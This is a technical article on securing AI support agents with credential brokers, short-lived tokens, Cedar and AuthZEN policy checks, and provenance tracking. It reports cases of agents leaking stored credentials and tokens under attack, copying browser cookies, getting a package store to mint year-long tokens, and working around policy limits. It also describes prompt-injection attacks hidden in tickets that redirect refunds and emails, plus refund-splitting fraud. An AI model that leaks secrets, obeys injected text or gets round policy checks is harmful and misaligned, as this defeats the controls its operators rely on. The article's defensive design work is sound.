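Even then, a hijacked agent can use the key where it is. Fett and colleagues say DPoP cannot prevent malicious code inside a web page from calling the page's signing key without copying it. An agent that follows injected instructions is in much the same position. They also note that malicious code could sign proofs dated in the future and send them out with the token for later use. A service can block this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just supplied.

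### Keeping the credential away from the model

The retailer can go further and keep the token from the agent altogether. The agent sends a credential broker a request, such as "read record 4821", with no credential attached. The broker checks which agent is asking, adds the token, forwards the request and returns only the result. Lynch and Panchal's tool server does this for the database password, although the agent program still holds the exchanged OAuth token.

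The case for a broker is that agents may disclose secrets they can read. Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests at Okta, a company that sells identity management, in *Phishing the agent*. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on various language models, and gave it access to files, accounts and passwords. In one test, they asked it to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. Although nobody had asked it to reveal any credentials, the agent typed its whole credential store into the email field, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub access token.

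That agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model whose makers designed it to operate without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence of how often a mainstream model would do the same. SC Media's account of the test omits this detail.

The tests on Anthropic's Claude models are more relevant to most companies. Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account a user used to control an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token without showing it in the chat, and it displayed the token in a terminal window on the user's computer. They then reset the agent, which made it forget what was on the screen, and asked for a screenshot. The agent posted a screenshot showing the token to the chat. In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token for a Gmail account and immediately warned that this was unsafe.

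Claude models also refused many suspicious requests, and Kirk and Daly report individual cases without saying how often each attack failed. Okta also has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, the cases show that a refusal in one conversation doesn't guarantee a refusal in the next. If an agent resists 999 out of 1,000 attempts, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting the secret at least once, whereas an agent that never receives the secret can't disclose it.

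The tests suggest how to build a broker, although they didn't include one. The agent in the pie test had been told it could use a credential management tool. In the screenshot test, the agent had full access to Apple's Keychain, a secure password store. Encrypted storage protects a secret from other people, but it does little good here if the agent can retrieve the secret. A broker should return the result of using a credential and have no function that returns the credential itself.

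The broker should also send each credential only to the service that accepts it. If the agent can choose any address, hidden instructions can make it send a request to an attacker's server, and the broker will attach the token. Some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages, so the broker should remove credentials from replies too. It should run under a separate account or on a separate machine from the agent, because an agent with a command line may otherwise be able to read the broker's files.

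Logged-in browser sessions need the same care. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, the agent had opened a separate browser that wasn't logged in to the user's X account. It accepted a suggestion to copy the login cookies from the user's ordinary browser into its own, and failed only because of technical problems. A broker that holds the API keys doesn't protect cookies stored on the same computer.

A broker still can't prevent misuse of the access it provides. If a hijacked or overreaching agent requests a false refund within the $100 limit, the broker will attach a valid token to the request.

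### What long-lived tokens allowed in the Drift theft

Moving credentials into a central store protects them from the agent, but it also gives attackers one place to find them all. In 2025, attackers found such a store at Salesloft, which makes Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Drift held OAuth tokens so that it could pass visitors' enquiries to each company's Salesforce system, where sales and support staff keep customer records.

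Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* traces the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attackers entered between March and June. They then took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. They didn't have to trick the chatbot, so keeping the tokens out of the model's context would not have helped.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers had also taken tokens for other services connected to Salesloft, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure. The Hacker News (2025) reported at the time that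 Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations.

The attackers also took refresh tokens. An access token gives access to a service and usually expires soon, while a refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens from the issuer without the user's involvement. Drift presumably needed refresh tokens because a website chatbot runs at all hours, including when no employee is logged in to approve anything. But a thief with a stolen refresh token can also obtain new access tokens, so the short life of each one offers little protection.

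Okta argues that the real weakness was how long the tokens lasted, since many were months old and still valid. A timeline published by one victim, Cloudflare (2025), partly supports this. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift on its website, reconstructed the attackers' actions to the second. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system late on 12 August, returned on 13, 14 and 16 August to study the data, and exported the text of its support cases on 17 August.

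An access token that lasted 15 minutes, with no refresh token, would have expired after the first visit. The attackers would have had to return to Drift's store for a new one each time, giving someone more chances to notice. However, the export took only 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Attackers who knew they had 15 minutes could have skipped the days of study and copied the data at once.

A narrower scope might have prevented more. The stolen credential let the attackers list every type of record and export the full text of the support cases, in which Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens. A chatbot that passes on enquiries presumably doesn't need to export every past case. Binding the tokens to a key could also have helped. The attackers connected from rented servers and through Tor, an anonymity network, so they would have needed to steal Drift's private keys too or send their requests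 through Drift's own systems.

Cloudflare replaced the secrets for all services connected to its Salesforce system and now changes them weekly. About four and a half days passed between the attackers' first login and the export. A weekly change at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling within that period, and it would have stopped the export only if the attackers could not obtain the new secret. Weekly rotation is therefore an improvement over tokens that stay valid for months, but it still gives an attacker days to work.

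### How short-lived access turns back into standing access

If the issuer always grants the support agent a new 15-minute token when the old one expires, the agent effectively has standing access. Short lifetimes still limit a thief who has copied one token, but not a hijacked agent, which can request another.

Renewal should therefore depend on whether the task still needs the access. The retailer's issuer can check the ticket system and refuse renewal if the ticket is closed. Okta describes an agent whose 90-day token let it read customer data on day 45, although its task ended on day 10 and the responsible employee left on day 30. Fifteen-minute tokens would not have prevented this if the issuer had renewed them without checking the status of the task or the employee.

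A cap on total duration is a second limit. Lynch and Panchal's configuration gives Vault's own tokens both an ordinary lifetime and a maximum. But the tool server can log in to Vault again with a new exchanged token, so the cap works only if the issuer of those exchanged tokens also stops issuing them at some point. Refresh tokens can also extend access. Jones and colleagues expect that issuers typically won't provide one when a program trades one temporary token for another, but they allow it for work that continues after the user has left. An organisation that shortens its access tokens should find out which programs also hold refresh tokens and how long those last.

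A new token can also outlive the one the program exchanged for it. The standard creates no lasting link between the two, so if a user's login token expires at 08:05, the agent's token may still work until 08:15. Revoking the login token doesn't necessarily revoke the agent's token either.

Some services continue to allow access after a token expires because they cache the result of an earlier check to save time. If the record service caches each approval for ten minutes and last checks the 15-minute token just before it expires, the agent has access for almost 25 minutes. Similarly, a database may check the password only when a connection opens, so an existing session may continue after the account is deleted unless the database also ends the session. The retailer can test for both problems by keeping a connection open past the expiry time and trying to read a record.

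A short-lived credential can also be used to create a long-lived one. In the ConnectWise campaign, attackers planted secrets that were due to expire in 2028, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got the company's package store to issue tokens valid for a year. If the support agent's 15-minute token allowed it to create an API key, the token's expiry would offer little protection. No ordinary task's scope should include permission to create keys, accounts or applications, or to read stored secrets.

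Finally, many services offer only static keys. The retailer's email provider might issue one key that can send any message to anyone and never expires. The best remedy is a broker that holds the static key and requires a short-lived token from the agent for each ticket. The agent's access then ends on time even though the key never expires. A key stolen from the broker would still work until the retailer replaced it, so regular rotation is still worthwhile. Without a broker, the key often ends up where the agent can read it. Kirk and Daly found that when a service doesn't support OAuth, OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can access.

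### What short lifetimes cost

An agent that needs a fresh credential for each task stops working when the issuer goes down. Lynch and Panchal list this dependence on Vault as a limitation of dynamic secrets, along with the additional database connections. If the database and the issuer are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the agent can work 99.8% of the time. Depending on the issuer as well as the database raises its expected downtime from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5.

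Longer lifetimes make an issuer outage less disruptive, because a token that a program already holds will usually work until it expires. An agent with a 15-minute token can keep working through a five-minute outage if it renewed the token recently, but an agent with a one-minute token almost certainly can't. The retailer should run more than one copy of the issuer and decide in advance what happens when all of them fail. If staff respond by pasting a permanent key into the configuration, they may well leave it there after the outage ends.

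The added delay is probably small for most agents. In the logs of Bob's request, the whole exchange took about six seconds, from the web page's call to the agent's answer. Vault logged the new database account about 33 milliseconds after the tool server logged the start of the fetch. That gap comes from a single demonstration request and doesn't include the earlier token exchange. But agents spend seconds waiting for their model, so a few extra network calls per task will rarely matter. The delay would matter more for an agent that needs a new credential for each of hundreds of quick calls.

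Short-lived tokens are harder to use for long tasks. Okta notes that some agents run for days or weeks, for example to reconcile data, and a 15-minute token can't cover that. A token might also expire partway through a job, after the support agent has issued a refund but before it has recorded it in the customer's file. If the agent then starts over, the customer may be refunded twice.

The retailer can avoid this by dividing the work into steps and issuing a token for each, after checking that the task is still open. This is better than issuing tokens that last for the longest task it can imagine, because every short task would then carry the same long-lived token. The payment service should also recognise a repeated refund request by its ticket number and pay only once. When a step needs a user's authority and the user's login has expired, the issuer can ask the user to approve again. For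 a job that runs overnight, someone has to choose between letting it wait until morning and giving it a refresh token, ideally one bound to a key that the agent can't copy.

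## Checking each action against a policy before it runs

Even a narrow, short-lived refund token lets the support agent pay the wrong refund. To prevent that, the retailer has to check each refund with a component the model doesn't control before paying it.

### The path of one refund

Suppose customer 4821 writes that a parcel never arrived, and the model generates a call to refund $80 for order 7310. The call is text that names a refund tool, the order number and the amount, because the model can't make the payment itself. The agent program would pass this call straight to the payment service if there were no policy check. The check adds an enforcement point, which holds the call and sends a request to the decision point to determine whether it may go ahead.

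Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for that question, so that a company can combine an enforcement point from one supplier with a decision point from another. The standard's usual name is AuthZEN, after the working group that wrote it. Members of its parent body approved it in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). A request has four parts, which for this refund might be:

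| Part | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Customer 4821 | The signed token from the ticket system |
| Action | Issue a refund | The tool named in the model's call |
| Resource | Order 7310, with its owner, date and any fraud hold | The model supplies the number, the order database the rest |
| Context | $80, the current time, the support agent | The model supplies the amount, the enforcement point the rest |

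The check is only as reliable as the information in the last column. Hidden text in a ticket can control any value that comes from the model, so a rule should treat such values only as claims to test. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction between a customer's tier, which comes from a signed token, and an order quantity, which comes from the model. Yet one of its sample rules takes the order date from the tool's arguments. Unless another component verifies that date, a hijacked agent could claim that a year-old order was placed yesterday.

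The decision point evaluates its rules and returns true or false, optionally with reasons. If the result is true, the enforcement point sends the call to the payment service. If it is false, the enforcement point blocks the call and the agent gets a refusal.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a check

The support agent's prompt already sets a $100 refund limit. But the model processes that instruction, the customer's ticket and any text hidden in the ticket as one stream of tokens, and AWS notes that models don't reliably distinguish commands from data. The instruction makes a larger refund less likely, but it doesn't make any component check the amount before the money goes out.

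Agents break written rules even when nobody attacks them. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters on a simulated customer-service benchmark that gives each agent its company's policy in plain language. Without a check, the agents still executed at least 33 calls that changed something and broke the researchers' formal version of the rules.

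*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public game with a $5,000 prize, in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, the policy allowed almost everything, so the model was in effect the only defence. Players succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts, and the model declined to make the transfer call in about a quarter. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the game and sells the policy check, and players chose which level to attempt, so the exact rate probably won't carry over to a support agent, but it is still far too high for a defence that guards money.

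### A refund policy in Cedar

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules. AWS uses Cedar for policy checks in AgentCore, its service for running agents. These checks became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

Suppose the retailer decides that, with a limit it can enforce, it can afford to raise the ceiling from $100 to $500. Two rules cover refunds, with amounts in whole dollars:

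```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  resource.owner == principal &&
  context.now < resource.placedAt.offset(duration("30d")) &&
  context.amount < 500
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
) when { resource.fraudHold };
```

Cedar's "principal" is the same as AuthZEN's "subject", which is the customer in this example. The permit rule allows a refund if the order belongs to that customer and is under 30 days old, and the amount is below $500. The forbid rule blocks any refund on an order that the fraud team has put on hold.

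Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining rules. If any forbid rule is satisfied, the answer is Deny. Otherwise, if any permit rule is satisfied, the answer is Allow. If no rule is satisfied, the answer is again Deny. Here are three requests that the agent might make while handling customer 4821's ticket:

| Test | $80 for order 7310 | $80 for order 9055 | $200 for order 7402 |
|---|---|---|---|
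| Order belongs to customer 4821 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Under 30 days old | Yes, 12 days | Yes, 3 days | Yes, 5 days |
| Below $500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permit rule satisfied | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fraud hold, so forbid rule satisfied | No | No | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |

Order 9055 belongs to someone else, and the ticket contained hidden instructions for the agent to refund it. The request fails because no rule allows it, even though the retailer never wrote a rule against refunding other people's orders. Order 7402 meets every condition of the permit rule, but the fraud hold overrides that rule. The fraud team can therefore add a forbid rule without first reading everyone else's permit rules.

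AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's engine denies requests by default, that forbid rules override permit rules, and that the order in which rules are evaluated doesn't change the result. The proof doesn't show that the rules express what their owner wanted. In a refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. AWS offers a tool that finds rules that allow everything and rules that contradict themselves, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. A rule with the wrong limit is still consistent, so someone has to test it with a $500 refund to find the error.

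Omissions are more dangerous. The two rules above don't restrict where the money goes, so if the refund tool accepts a destination, an attacker can supply one through hidden text. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an injected instruction makes a retail agent put the price difference from an exchange on an attacker's gift card. The retailer should remove the destination argument from the tool or require the original payment method.

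A policy can also be too strict. On the hardest level of Uchibeke's game, none of 879 attempts succeeded under a policy that gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0. The result shows that players didn't get around the check, but a shop couldn't use that policy because it would block every payment. Sankar and colleagues measured this trade-off in a separate test of prompt injection. Their check cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents had permission only to read. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks didn't require changing any records, success on them stayed the same.

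The retailer can use AgentCore's log-only mode to find overly strict rules before they cause problems. According to AWS, the engine in this mode evaluates a rule on real requests and records the outcome without enforcing the rule.

### Inside the agent program

The retailer can put the enforcement point in any of four places, starting with the agent program itself. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes an enforcement component for an agent-building toolkit. Just before each tool call, the component maps the user to Cedar's principal, the tool's name to the action, and the tool's arguments and session details to the context. If it can't identify the user, it denies every call.

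A check inside the agent program can use everything the program knows about the session, and it covers local tools that never touch the network. But the support agent has a command line, and the check can inspect only the command that starts a script. Once running, the script can contact the payment service unobserved. Uchibeke cites guidance from NVIDIA that application-level controls are insufficient for this reason. An attacker who takes over the agent program can also switch the check off.

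Moving the check into the operating system covers more of what a script does, because a script still has to go through it to open files and connections. *ActPlane* (2026) describes such a system, which slowed whole workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%.

Evaluating the rules takes almost no time. *AgentWall* (2026) measured an average of 0.198 milliseconds over nine test cases. The other steps in a check take longer. In *CATP* (2026), a check for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex added a median of about 85 milliseconds per call because it also loaded the policy and wrote a tamper-evident log entry to disk. Uchibeke's local version took 174 milliseconds, mostly to start a Python process. The cloud version took 53 milliseconds, not counting the network trip.

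### At the tool gateway

AgentCore's gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools, outside the agent's code. It blocks every call unless a policy allows it. The gateway's tool list also omits any tool the policy would always deny, so the model doesn't waste turns trying to use it.

But hiding a tool doesn't stop a hijacked agent from calling it. Baran (2026) points out in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* that an agent may assemble its own tool list or contact the tool server directly. Baran's company, Cerbos, sells a decision point, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, so the retailer has to keep keys for the payment service away from the agent and block direct connections.

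The gateway also has limited information. AgentCore's rules use the tool's arguments and the user's token, which don't include a trusted record of who owns an order or when the customer placed it. The retailer would have to supply those facts from the order database or check them elsewhere. Baran adds that a gateway may decide after reading only the first part of a long request, up to a size limit.

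AWS says evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the number of rules but gives no figure in milliseconds. Uchibeke's 53 milliseconds is a rough guide to how long a remote decision takes.

### At the network boundary

A firewall or proxy can prevent the agent's machine from connecting to anything except the gateway. This makes the gateway hard to bypass, even for a script the agent has started.

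A simple network rule can check where a request is going but not what it is for. In Uchibeke's example, an agent with a $100 limit sends a $500 charge to an approved payment service, and the network allows it. Some systems read more of the traffic, such as ceLLMate, which Uchibeke cites. It matches a browser agent's web requests to actions, adding 7% to 15% latency.

An approved destination can also relay traffic to other places, as OpenAI's package store did for its agents in July 2026.

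### At the data service

The payment service and the customer database can check requests themselves. These checks apply to every caller, even an outsider with a stolen key. The payment service can also look up the order's owner and age directly, so it is the natural place for the refund rule.

Help Net Security reports that, for reading data, Rittenhouse and Johnson would apply the user's permissions when each query runs, so that records the user isn't allowed to see never enter the model's context. If the system filtered only the answer, those records would still be in the context, where hidden instructions could exploit them.

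The service has less information about why the request was made. It can confirm that customer 4821 owns order 7310, but not that the parcel is late, unless another system provides the delivery status. An attacker could still bypass its check by using a second copy of the data, such as a backup, or an administrator's credential.

| Place | What it can check | How a compromised agent gets around it | Measured delay |
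|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Tool, arguments, session | Runs a script or disables the check | 0.2 ms for the rules alone (*AgentWall*), about 85 ms with logging (*CATP*) |
| Tool gateway | Tool, arguments, user's token | Contacts the service directly | 53 ms plus the network trip for a remote decision (Uchibeke) |
| Network boundary | Destination, sometimes the web request | Uses an approved destination as a relay | 7–15% for ceLLMate (Uchibeke) |
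| Data service | The record itself and every caller | Finds another copy or an administrator's credential | Depends on the service's own queries |

The retailer should probably check actions in all four places, with different rules in each. The refund conditions belong in the payment service and the general list of allowed tools in the gateway. A network rule forces traffic through the gateway, and a check on the agent's machine covers the commands it runs there.

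The combined delay of 85 milliseconds adds only roughly 1% to 4% to a single model turn, which takes 2 to 10 seconds according to *ActPlane*. Using a second language model as the judge is slower. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), each judgement took 1.2 seconds, so the system settled most decisions with fixed checks and consulted the judge on only 3.1% of them. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports 150 to 500 milliseconds for similar checks. A judge can catch actions that no rule covers, but persuasive text can mislead it too, so it shouldn't be able to overrule a written limit.

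### When the decision point is down

If the decision point doesn't respond, the enforcement point can either refuse the call (failing closed) or let it run (failing open). If it fails open, an attacker can overload the decision point and then request a refund that the policy would have blocked.

Under AuthZEN, a refusal is a normal reply containing "false", while an error code means that the policy check itself failed. An enforcement point that blocks only on "false" would therefore allow actions whose check returned an error, so enforcement points should require an explicit "true".

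Failing closed reduces availability. If failures are independent, a decision point that is available 99.9% of the time adds almost nine hours a year to the downtime expected from the database and the credential issuer. Running a copy of the decision point beside each enforcement point would avoid much of this added downtime.

The retailer also needs a plan for the outage. Baran cites guidance from CoSAI, an industry group on AI security, which requires gateways for highly capable agents to fail closed and have a safe fallback, such as handing the work to a person or halting the agent. The support agent could keep answering questions from public product pages while refunds wait for staff. This deliberate exception for harmless reads is much safer than failing open for everything.

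A rule can fail even while the decision point is running. If the order database returns an order without the fraud-hold field, Cedar can't evaluate the forbid rule, so it skips it, and the permit rule alone allows the refund. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because otherwise one faulty rule added to a hundred working ones could block every request. Cedar's response lists any errors, so the enforcement point can refuse the request whenever the list isn't empty. The Strands component always denies a call when evaluation fails, but it has a "proceed" setting for failures in the code that looks up the user or the context, which the retailer should leave off.

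The forbid rule is also safer with the condition `unless { resource has fraudHold && !resource.fraudHold }`, because it then blocks the refund if the `fraudHold` field is missing.

### What the agent does after a refusal

*A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* demonstrates an agent that receives a refusal as an ordinary tool result, with a reason, and continues planning. The agent may then choose a safer action, ask for clarification, seek approval or give up.

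Telling an agent why a call was refused seems to help somewhat. In the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no check, 68.9% when told only that a refused call had not run, and 70.9% when told which rule the call broke and given a hint. Agents recovered from 48 refusals with the hint, compared with 34 without it. Four of the five models did better with hints, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, so the result for any one model could easily be noise.

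Giving a reason for blocking an action may also bring a hijacked agent back to its original task, according to *Sapien* (2026). In an example from *Environment Steering* (2026), an agent is about to reveal the wrong person's social security number. The refusal includes an instruction to expose only the requested patient's number, and the agent writes a new answer from the right record.

The agent may instead look for another way to do what the policy forbids. Nick Davis of Okta, quoted by the OpenID Foundation (2026), says that today's agents work around policy boundaries "in increasingly complex ways". He offers no figures, and Okta sells products that address this problem, but OpenAI's agents did find a new route out within two days of losing the old one. If the payment service refuses a $620 refund, the support agent might issue store credit, send a discount code or split the refund into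 two payments of $310. The retailer should list every tool that gives money away and put limits on all of them.

Detailed reasons help attackers too. A fraudster who learns from a message that the limit is $500 can ask for $499. AuthZEN allows separate explanations for administrators and users, so the log can hold the exact rule while the agent gets a vaguer explanation. This helps only a little, because anyone who can try several amounts will soon find the limit.

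Repeating a refused call is pointless unless the facts have changed, since Cedar returns the same decision for the same request. Repeating a call that timed out is riskier, because the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. The payment service can recognise the repeat if both requests carry the same identifier, called an idempotency key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a time-out. When the prompt also contained another key labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid one in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the other key was labelled "Alternative key string", it reused the valid one in 39 of 40. Two larger models in the same family, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes. The enforcement point should set the key itself, so that a change of label can't lead to a customer being refunded twice.

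### When to ask a person

Some refunds above $500 are legitimate, but a fixed rule can't distinguish them from the rest. In such cases, the decision point can return "not yet" and list what is missing. Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, so the enforcement point has to produce this third outcome. Uchibeke's system defines this outcome, but the reference version doesn't implement it yet.

The OpenID Foundation published a draft in June 2026 for handling such cases. For a $620 refund, the agent would record a reference to the pending request and move on to other work. Once a manager approves the refund, the enforcement point would query the decision point again, with the approval included in the context. If the fraud team has put the order on hold in the meantime, the answer would still be Deny, because the approval is one input to the policy and doesn't override it.

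The approval has to be specific, or an agent could get approval for $620 on one order and use it on another. Sankar and colleagues tie each approval to one exact proposal and one state of the records, and it works only once. The manager should also see the order and amount from the payment service's own records, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the model is. AWS warns that relying on people as the main control leads to approval fatigue, where reviewers approve requests without reading them. If the retailer pays 1,000 refunds a day and a careful review takes 30 seconds, reviewing all of them takes more than eight hours. If 2% exceed $500, reviewing only those takes ten minutes. The retailer should save approvals for actions that are rare, costly and hard to reverse, and refuse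 outright anything nobody would approve.

### Eleven refunds under the limit

A fraudster with eleven recent orders asks for a $460 refund on each. Every request satisfies the permit rule, so the retailer pays out $5,060. The fraudster may need only one order, because the rule doesn't check whether the retailer has already refunded it. Uchibeke calls this kind of attack structuring, after the practice of splitting a payment to stay below a threshold, and concedes that a system judging each call independently will miss it.

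Cedar does not store earlier requests. AWS left out loops and stored state to keep decisions fast and easy to analyse, so another component has to count earlier calls and pass the total to Cedar as context. The Strands component counts successful calls to each tool, and its documentation shows a rule that stops an agent after four emails. The same limit on refunds would still allow four payments of $499, a total of $1,996.

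The counter also covers only one agent's session. The retailer starts a fresh agent for each ticket, so the count restarts at zero for each of a fraudster's eleven tickets. To limit the total, the retailer needs a shared record of what all its agents have paid to each customer. Each agent must reserve its refund in that record before the payment runs, or two agents could read the same total and both pay.

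## Writing policies that depend on what the agent has already read and done

A rule that examines only the current call can't stop the eleven refunds of $460, because each is acceptable on its own. It also can't reliably stop the support agent from emailing out customer data in response to the parcel ticket, because sending email is part of the agent's job. To catch both, the policy check needs memory. This may include history, such as how much the agents have refunded to a customer or which tools they have run. It may also include provenance, a record of where a value came from, such as the customer's account or the text of a ticket for an email address.

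### A running total for refunds

The retailer can stop the split refunds with a shared ledger of what all its agents have paid to each customer. Before each decision, the enforcement point looks up the customer's refunds over the past 30 days and passes the total to Cedar. The permit rule for refunds then needs one more condition:

```
context.refundedLast30Days + context.amount < 500
```

The fraudster's first refund passes, because 0 + 460 is below 500. The second fails, because 460 + 460 is 920, and the other nine fail for the same reason. The retailer loses $460 instead of $5,060. An honest customer who returns two $300 items will also exceed the limit, so a manager should review the second refund.

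The condition belongs in the permit rule because Cedar skips a rule it can't evaluate, as with the missing fraud-hold field. If the ledger supplies no total, Cedar skips the permit rule, so no rule allows the refund and Cedar returns Deny.

While Cedar evaluates a refund, the ledger has to lock the customer's entry so that no other agent can act on the same total. If the decision is Allow, the ledger records the $460 as reserved before it releases the lock. If the payment fails, the ledger cancels the reservation, but if the payment service times out, the ledger should keep the reservation until the outcome of the payment is known.

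A fraudster who opens eleven customer accounts gets eleven separate totals. Keeping another total for each payment card makes this harder.

### Where an email address came from

The hidden text in the parcel ticket supplies an address for the stolen data. The retailer therefore wants to ban email to outside addresses that came from a ticket. Here are four emails that the agent might try to send:

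| Recipient | Source of the address | Outside the company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Customer's account record | Yes | Allow |
| The attacker | Hidden text in the ticket | Yes | Deny |
| The warehouse team | Company directory | No | Allow |
| The customer, at a new address | Customer's message in the ticket | Yes | Deny |

The rule has the drawback of blocking the customer's new address, but software can't reliably distinguish what the customer wrote from what someone else hid in a document the customer forwarded. The customer can log in and change the address on the account, and the agent may then use it.

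The rule should allow only addresses from listed trusted sources, because checking whether an address appears in the ticket is unreliable. An attacker can spell out an address in words and let the model assemble it, so the finished address never appears in the ticket. A rule that requires the address to match the account record still blocks the email.

The account record also has to stay trustworthy. If the support agent can edit it, an attacker can use hidden text to instruct the agent to save the attacker's address there and then send the email. The retailer has to either deny the agent write access to the address field or keep the label "came from a ticket" attached to the address when the agent saves it.

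If the agent only replies to customers, a reply tool with no recipient argument is simpler than any of this. The retailer needs provenance when the agent must sometimes write to others, such as a courier.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a general version of this check. The policy author marks certain arguments as protected, such as the recipient of a payment, and labels each source as trusted or untrusted. AgentCap records which values each source supplied and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted sources supplied its value. It therefore rejects a recipient named only in an injected bank record, but accepts the same recipient if the user also named it in the request.

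A stricter approach treats everything the agent does after reading untrusted text as suspect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks an email to an outside recipient if it contains sensitive data and untrusted text has influenced it. The support agent reads an untrusted ticket and a sensitive customer record in nearly every job, so this rule would block nearly every reply.

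The paper also measures the difference on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office systems and hides attacks in what the tools return. Under a policy that barred consequential actions once untrusted text had entered the context, agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks. Rules about individual actions and arguments raised that to 62.5%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%.

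### Influence and authority across several agents

If the retailer has one agent read tickets and another pay refunds, the refund agent receives only a message from the ticket agent. A check on the refund call alone wouldn't reveal whether that message repeats hidden text from a ticket.

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, handles this with a graph of events. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point on the graph, and a line connects it to every later event it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language well suited to following such chains. Two lines are enough to trace the influence of a ticket:

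```
Tainted(e) :- TicketText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". An event is tainted if it is ticket text or depends on another tainted event. FORGE applies the rules repeatedly, so the taint passes from the ticket to the first agent's message and then to the second agent's refund call. The same would happen with any number of agents in between. FORGE treats a model's output as depending on everything in its conversation. This can block harmless actions, but it removes the need to identify which sentence influenced the model.

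The graph can also show whether an agent has the approval it needs. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health outcomes. Each agent had to get a supervisor's approval before it read drug labels from a US government database, and approval from an earlier session didn't count. In 15 runs without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none and still reached the correct conclusion in all 15 runs. The average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

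AgentCap limits the authority that one agent can give another. It issues a signed token for each approved call, and a separate gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call. In a sample banking policy from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already have a valid token for checking the balance, so the policy takes into account what the agent has done. An agent that passes a token on must follow these limits, where the marked letters describe the new token:

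a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When one agent delegates to another, the delegated token must cover the same action and resource as the original. It can't allow more calls or expire later, and it must allow fewer further handovers. If a supervisor's token allows three reads of record 4821 and two handovers, the supervisor can give a worker two reads and one handover, but not access to a different record. The gateway checks every signature back to the original token. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

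AgentCap also records refusals, and each one lowers the agent's trust score. Under the default settings, an agent loses write access after two refusals in a row and all access after three. An honest agent that misunderstands a rule could lose access in the same way.

### Permissions that change with the task

The refund and email rules apply to every ticket. An agent with more varied work also needs permissions that fit each task, and *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adjust those permissions as the agent learns more.

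In an example from Progent, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. A language model drafts a policy from the request that permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies and finds that the new one allows more calls, so the change needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This removes permissions without adding any, so Progent applies it automatically.

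One of the recent emails contains hidden text that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this text leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver will flag the change as an expansion. The reviewer still has to refuse it, even though the legitimate request for Slack access also came from an email. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a reviewer would at least have time to read them.

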